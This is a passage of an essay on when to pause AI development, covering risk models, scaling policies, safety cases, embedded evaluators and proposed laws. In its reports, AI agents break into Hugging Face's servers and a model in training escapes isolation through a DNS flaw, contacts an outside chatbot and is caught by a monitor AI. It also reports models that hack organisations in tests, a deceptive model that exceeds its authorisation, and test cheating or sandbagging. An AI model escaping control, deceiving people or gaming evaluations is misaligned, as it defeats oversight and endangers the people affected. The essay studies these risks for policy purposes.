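If other dangers reduce the future's value by 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the 38-year wait falls to about 17 years. So people who care about future generations still have a reason not to wait indefinitely, and they need to estimate how dangerous the world would be without superintelligence.

A pause might also become permanent. Suppose a pause would reduce the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, and that humanity would lose nearly all of its potential if it never built superintelligence. The pause would then be a mistake if it had more than about an 11% chance of never ending (1 − 0.8/0.9).

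*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* objects that *Astronomical Waste* concerned risks that would eliminate all intelligent life on Earth. If AI replaced humanity, intelligent life might still spread to other stars. Whether replacement would be a comparable loss depends on whether the AI systems could live worthwhile lives and how much people value the survival of humans in particular.

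### Replies to Bostrom

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that leaving out future generations makes Bostrom's conclusions reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he also argues that most people's preferences are nothing like the ones in Bostrom's model. He expects that most people, if asked, would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess rather than a survey result, but the model does leave out some things people care about. They can want humanity to continue, or want their children to grow up in a world they recognise, without expecting to live longer as a result.

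In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that a real surgical patient decides whether to have the operation, but Bostrom's calculation leaves out the patient's preferences. Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches superintelligence. The objection about consent applies even if Bostrom's figures are correct, because a gamble can be good for people on average and still be wrong to impose on them.

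Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the focus on present people as the correct view, all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more complicated ethics and thinks its consequences are worth working out separately. Some commenters were unconvinced because the paper states several conclusions, including the comparison with surgery, without repeating that condition. One added that earlier generations who reasoned the same way would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality.

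Another commenter defended the focus on people alive today. Governments spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future, and participants in one survey did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest way. This suggests that many people give future generations less weight than *Astronomical Waste* does, but it does not show that they give those generations no weight, or that they would accept a large risk of extinction in exchange for longer lives.

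Some outcomes could also be worse than death. One critic fears that a few powerful people will use superintelligence to permanently dominate everyone else. In Bostrom's model, the worst result of a launch is death, so including such outcomes would lower the acceptable risk.

### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), with wealth as the main benefit. In his basic example, using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. Society can stop using it at any time and keep the wealth it has gained. At the start, a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year.

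Suppose a 10% rise in consumption is worth the same to people however rich they are. If we measure value in units of a year's consumption at the start, another year of AI adds about 0.1, while a 1% chance of losing a life worth 6 is an expected loss of 0.06, so society should continue. But each year of growth also adds 0.1 to the value of life. After 40 years life is worth 10, the expected loss from a 1% risk is 0.1, and society should stop. People would then be consuming about 55 times as much as at the start, but the chance of extinction along the way would have been about one in three.

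Small changes to the assumptions give very different answers. If the value of a further 10% rise halves whenever consumption doubles, society should stop using the AI after four or five years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss from it is 0.12 from the start, and society should not use the AI at all.

Like Bostrom, Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI would also help them live longer. In his basic model, two people who agree on the danger can disagree about whether to proceed because they value extra wealth differently. The model leaves out safety research, so it can't be used to work out how long to wait for a safer system.

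### When does a pause lower the total risk?

Bostrom's model treats the launch as a single event. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) instead spreads the risk over the period in which AI progresses from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at almost everything. Operating a capable model adds risk every month, and creating a more capable one adds a separate risk. A pause stops the risk from new models but not from the existing one. Safety research during the pause reduces both risks later.

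Gan adds up the hazard rates over the whole period. A total hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so a total of 1.386 corresponds to 75%. For a short pause, after which development resumes at the speed it would otherwise have had:

Hazard saved per month of pause = mA − w

A pause lowers the total risk only if mA is greater than w, where m is the monthly rate at which research reduces later hazard, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard from the model in use during the pause.

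Gan's main scenario uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% probability of catastrophe. Gan chose m so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce that probability to 40%, the group's estimate for a system of strict safety rules. The fall to 40% is therefore an assumption of the model, not evidence that a pause would work so well. This assumption implies that a year of research removes about 64% of later hazard. If research removed only 10% a year, the same pause would lower the probability from 75% to about 72% under the same formula.

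The timing of a pause matters too. In Gan's scenario, a pause with the usual amount of safety research stops being worthwhile after about month 16, because by then the model in use is already dangerous and there is little hazard left that new knowledge could reduce. Bostrom's case for pausing late assumes instead that developers can hold a finished system without much danger, which would make w close to zero.

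A later pause can also be better in Gan's model if stronger AI makes safety research more productive and early findings become outdated. If research is three times as productive by the end of the period and half of the early knowledge stops being useful, the best time to start a 12-month pause is about month 9. But starting then instead of at once only lowers the probability of catastrophe from 30% to 27%.

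Slowing down can increase the danger if research achieves nothing. In that case, limits on computing power that lengthened development from 18 to 30 months would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would use each dangerous model for longer.

Gan also considers a regulator who wants to promise that risk will not exceed about 1.6% a month for each of three companies and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late. No rule can guarantee both if safety research might be less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. A plan that devotes the first year entirely to safety research, then resumes development and uses all spare computing power for safety, keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. At that level, the plan leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI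 services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two.

A regulator who was sure that research was as productive as the scenario assumes could keep both promises and lose only 4.1%. Evidence about how productive safety research is would therefore be valuable even before anyone decides whether to pause. Without it, people may accept a delay that achieves little or reject one that would have greatly reduced the danger.

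### What happens to computing power during a pause?

Developers who stop training stronger models may still gain access to more and better chips. When the pause ends, they could use this extra computing power, often called an "overhang", to make sudden progress. If computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a developer that resumes after two years has 16 times as much as when it stopped. People would have less time to adapt to each new model, and less experience with weaker ones.

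Gan finds that an overhang can sometimes reduce risk. Even if researchers learn nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the developer later spends less time with each dangerous model. This holds only if doubling the speed of progress no more than doubles the monthly danger of creating new models. If rushing makes developers careless or leaves too little time for tests, the extra danger could outweigh the benefit.

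Regulators could avoid sudden progress by keeping some limits after the pause. In Gan's plan, the developer pauses for a year, then resumes with a quarter of its original share of computing power for research, which is enough to progress at the original speed. But regulators would have to enforce those limits just as companies became eager to catch up.

### Would a pause hand the lead to someone else?

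A pause that binds only careful developers can increase the danger. Suppose the leading company's system has a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe, and a pause would reduce that to 10%. A less careful rival's system has a 50% risk. If the chance that the rival launches first because of the pause is q, the total risk is:

10% × (1 − q) + 50% × q

This is below 20% only if q is less than 25%. The calculation assumes that the rival would otherwise never launch a dangerous system. If the rival would eventually launch one anyway, the pause does less harm by letting it go first.

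Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead for safety work, because this needs no new authority and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Some companies have already paused parts of their work for short periods. But Bostrom judged in 2026 that any lead was only a few months, so such a pause would have to be short.

A government moratorium can last longer, but Bostrom warns that it might exempt military projects, which would make AI development more secretive and more focused on destructive uses. An international agreement could cover those projects too, but some countries might cheat or refuse to join, and strict enforcement could require dangerous concentrations of power. Pausing too early might also discredit the idea before a pause would be most useful.

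*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how growing computing power affects an agreement between rivals. A rival would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of a pause, but less than six after both sides have complied for two years. In the main scenario, the model supports review dates only up to about month 19, or month 25 if both sides continue safety research. The modeled probability of catastrophe is 80% if the rivals race and 6.7% if they both keep to a two-year pause. These figures depend heavily on how quickly AI would otherwise develop. If full-speed development took 36 months instead of 18, the same pause would leave a 26% risk.

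## Which rules let decisions change as understanding grows?

People who fix the length of a pause in advance have to guess how fast they will learn. They can instead agree on which evidence will change the decision, as Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit does. Such a rule has to deal with what the International AI Safety Report of 2026, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on early evidence may adopt measures that prove needless or ineffective, while those that wait for strong evidence may be too late to prevent the harm. How well a rule handles this dilemma depends on what evidence triggers a change, who judges the evidence, and what happens if the theory behind the trigger is wrong.

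### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to adopt a safeguard once tests show that a model has a certain ability. For example, Anthropic promised stronger protection against misuse and theft for any model that could help people make biological weapons. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds. "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and requires safeguards before release. "Critical" capability could open up new routes, and requires safeguards during development as well.

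People can agree to require a safeguard once a model seems to need it without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe, and nobody pays for the safeguard before then. This kind of rule worked fairly well for Anthropic's first demanding threshold. The company built filters to block dangerous requests about biology and chemistry, and switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025.

Anthropic (2026) found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

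Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. The table compares the earlier versions with version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic does not train or deploy the model | Anthropic promises to delay only under certain competitive conditions |
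| Security against theft by governments | A commitment for future models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Safeguards for future models | Increasingly strict levels of safeguards | A strong argument that the risk is low |
| Public reporting | Reports on particular models | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of non-binding goals |

The main reason for the change was competition. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if it clearly leads its competitors, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

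Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They still worry that the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. The old promise was weaker than it looked, though, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protections. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's account of the rewrite, concedes that readers could easily think the company's commitment was stricter than it was.

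The threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to tell whether a condition has been met. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. If a combined measure of computing power and efficiency normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) instead. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because that interval includes 2, METR could not determine whether the pace had doubled, even after a long investigation with unusual access.

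On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it relied on its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones. Using forecasts lets the rule respond sooner, because benchmark scores rise only after the research that raised them. However, the rule is also harder to check, because METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts.

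Meeting the threshold does not by itself require a pause. Anthropic plans to improve its security, record all critical development work, test its models' behaviour more systematically and publish reports for outside review. Anthropic also judges its own progress. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, for instance, it reported that it was almost three months early in meeting a goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards.

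Anthropic slowed down at the end of November. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that it postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard. Outsiders could not have predicted the delay from the published thresholds.

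If the theory behind the thresholds is wrong, the rule can miss a danger. Anthropic's February rewrite of its policy removed references to cyber operations, which the company had been assessing without a formal threshold. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists this among several such incidents. The policy is meant to cover only catastrophes, and these incidents were not catastrophes, but they could have been early signs of one.

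A threshold can also be too cautious. Anthropic's early policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In 2024 the company decided that these abilities, at the level it had chosen, didn't justify those safeguards, and it made the threshold a trigger for further tests instead. Under a fixed rule, the unneeded requirement would have stayed. But the company that proposes loosening a threshold also benefits from the change, so outsiders find it hard to tell whether the change reflects better understanding or convenience.

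Tests can mislead as well. When METR (2026) measured the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the model's cheating. A model that deliberately underperformed could stay below a threshold it should have crossed, and in 2025 OpenAI was still developing ways to test for this.

### Safety cases

Under an if-then commitment, development continues until someone finds evidence of danger. A safety case instead puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show that the next step is safe enough before taking it. The difference matters most when test results are ambiguous, because the developer can then proceed under an if-then commitment but not under a safety case.

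OpenAI moved towards safety cases after its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. In August it stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two causes, the break-in and early evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

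OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages, which are research, use by staff, and release to customers. The model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI assumes it can't fully trust the model and relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains access to real systems, OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour.

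This arrangement had already been tested on 20 September, when isolation failed and a model in training gained limited access to the internet. The model used a flaw in the settings of the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Training and evaluation resumed on 1 October, without any live internet access.

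The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian report, adds that the model had contacted an outside chatbot and that another AI, assigned to monitor the training, had detected this. OpenAI has since built a central control system. Before a model produces any output, the software running it checks for permission from this system, which blocks the output if someone has stopped the job. Stopping a job takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores earlier permissions for a short time. If the control system breaks down, models used in frontier research cannot produce anything until it recovers.

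The September incident is good evidence for using several kinds of protection, since one failed and another caught the failure. It is weaker evidence that one safeguard will keep catching another's failures, because a single cause can defeat several at once, as in the Browns Ferry fire. A model capable enough to escape its isolation may also be better at evading the monitor.

OpenAI also held back a finished model in late September, cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a normal business decision because the model would not have been good for users. That makes it an easy test of the review process compared with a model that customers wanted and that seemed dangerous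 only to the safety staff.

The people who judge a safety case mostly work for the company that wrote it. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review decisions, and a board committee of its controlling foundation may oversee them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and an independent trust must also approve the assessment if a major part of its argument is that competitors' models already impose similar risks.

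Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an example of such an argument. Its section on misaligned models makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The report also lists ways the argument could fail. For example, models may recognise tests more often than researchers think, and their abilities or aims may change suddenly as they grow.

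The seventh claim, that Anthropic has considered the right threats, is the most vulnerable to an immature theory. If Anthropic has left out a threat, strong evidence for the other claims gives no protection against it. The safety margins for Castle Bravo likewise gave no protection against debris from the stratosphere, which the planners had wrongly assumed would fall too slowly to endanger anyone nearby. The evidence may also become less reliable. Anthropic's scaling policy says that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, reviewers must consider whether AI has manipulated the results.

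OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. If developers followed the rule strictly, they might have to stop for a long time, until the theory was good enough. If they accepted weaker arguments so that work could continue, the burden of proof would partly return to the people who are worried.

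### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can judge these arguments better if they can see the evidence. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows what such access can achieve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold for automated research. METR also thought the public version of Anthropic's report understated how much progress had sped up. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met. The timing does not prove that the review changed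 the company's mind, but the review did give readers information that was missing from the public report.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will check the quality of the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training.

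Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation with anyone the company hasn't already approved. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

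According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave confidential information out of what it publishes, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can make the refusal public. Mowshowitz mainly objects that the access falls far short of what Altman promised. He also objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

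The scope of an evaluation matters most when the company is wrong about where the danger comes from. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which could reveal failures that nobody was looking for. The agreed project instead focuses on one training run. If the serious danger comes from how staff use a finished model, even a thorough study of that run could miss it. Evaluators may also share the company's assumptions, because many of them come from the same small research community.

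Independence is also a matter of degree. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies provide the access and computing credit it needs. An evaluator that loses a company's cooperation may be unable to continue.

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported on 3 December. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

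Auditors usually compare what a company does with a standard. They can discover that a company skipped a required test, but they will also pass a company that meets an inadequate standard. Evaluators with time to explore have a better chance of finding a danger the standard doesn't list. Neither auditors nor evaluators can stop a model, so what they find changes a decision only if the company, the public or a government acts on it.

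### Resilience instead of limits

Narayanan and Kapoor would rely much less on controlling development. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly, but over decades. After a method is invented, companies still have to build useful products, and people and organisations have to change how they work, which is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. If this is right, society will have time to see many harms while they are still small.

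Like Wildavsky, they therefore recommend resilience, through measures such as stronger cyber defences, protection for whistleblowers, and systems for reporting incidents. They also want governments to pay for research that reduces uncertainty about the risks. These policies are robust because they would be useful whether AI develops quickly or slowly. They think restricting who can build advanced AI is not a robust policy, because the limits would be hard to enforce and would concentrate AI in a few companies, so one failure could affect everyone.

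Under this approach, decisions change mostly in response to evidence of harm that has happened or nearly happened. That evidence is judged by regulators in each field, courts, and the organisations that use AI. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an example. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

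The summer's incidents support both sides. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, a week before OpenAI announced its part in it, and the damage was recoverable. Better defences would have helped whatever the agents' motives were. But the agents were being tested inside OpenAI, and slow adoption by businesses gives no protection against harm that a model causes before its release.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan updated the argument in November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, though they don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They still think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence. They also see a widening gap between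 AI's performance on tasks whose answers a computer can check, where it does very well, and its performance on open-ended tasks. AI research includes many checkable tasks, which may be why it is speeding up before most other work. METR found no significant bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further progress.

An obvious objection, which Wildavsky also faced, is that resilience works only when people can recover from the harm. If the first serious failure is extinction or a permanent loss of control, evidence of harm will come too late to act on.

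This reply is a decisive argument against relying on recovery alone, but resilience can also stop a small disaster from becoming a large one. In the fifth step of Carlsmith's chain, power-seeking AI goes from causing $1 trillion of damage to permanently disempowering nearly everyone. Secure computers, well-protected laboratories and backup power systems would make that harder. If they cut the probability of this step from 40% to 20%, Carlsmith's overall probability would fall by half. Nobody has tested whether such defences would work that well against a superintelligence, so people who think one may arrive soon have good reason to want limits too.

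### How much evidence should a law require?

The people who debate the evidence dilemma disagree less than it may seem. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should both rest on evidence and help to produce it, for instance by requiring companies to disclose more and protecting independent researchers. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell criticize a stricter view, that regulation should have to meet a high standard of evidence. They warn that such a standard can become an excuse for delay, as it did when tobacco companies kept calling for more research, and that AI companies control much of the evidence regulators would need. They also recommend laws that make companies gather and share information.

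Both sides can therefore support reporting rules and outside tests before anyone has proved a danger. Their disagreement matters more for laws that would stop or slow a project. Such laws do more harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary, so it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence. But nobody could supply proof of catastrophic harm in time if a legislator demanded it.

Experience with voluntary rules has strengthened the case for legal ones. Anthropic found that it could not make a strong case for action to other companies and governments when it was unsure whether models had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund argued that if competition prevents one company from stopping alone, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

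In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced work. Regulators could block a release, or even training and use inside a company, if they judged the risk unacceptable. Amodei still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported Amodei's earlier call to slow down, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it.

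No US law yet lets the federal government limit the pace of AI development. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals in Congress as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

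The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest of the three in controlling the pace of AI development. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI's abilities grow. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which also has not become law, would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

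Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. In the scenario Gan analysed, AI advancing at full speed also takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at almost everything.
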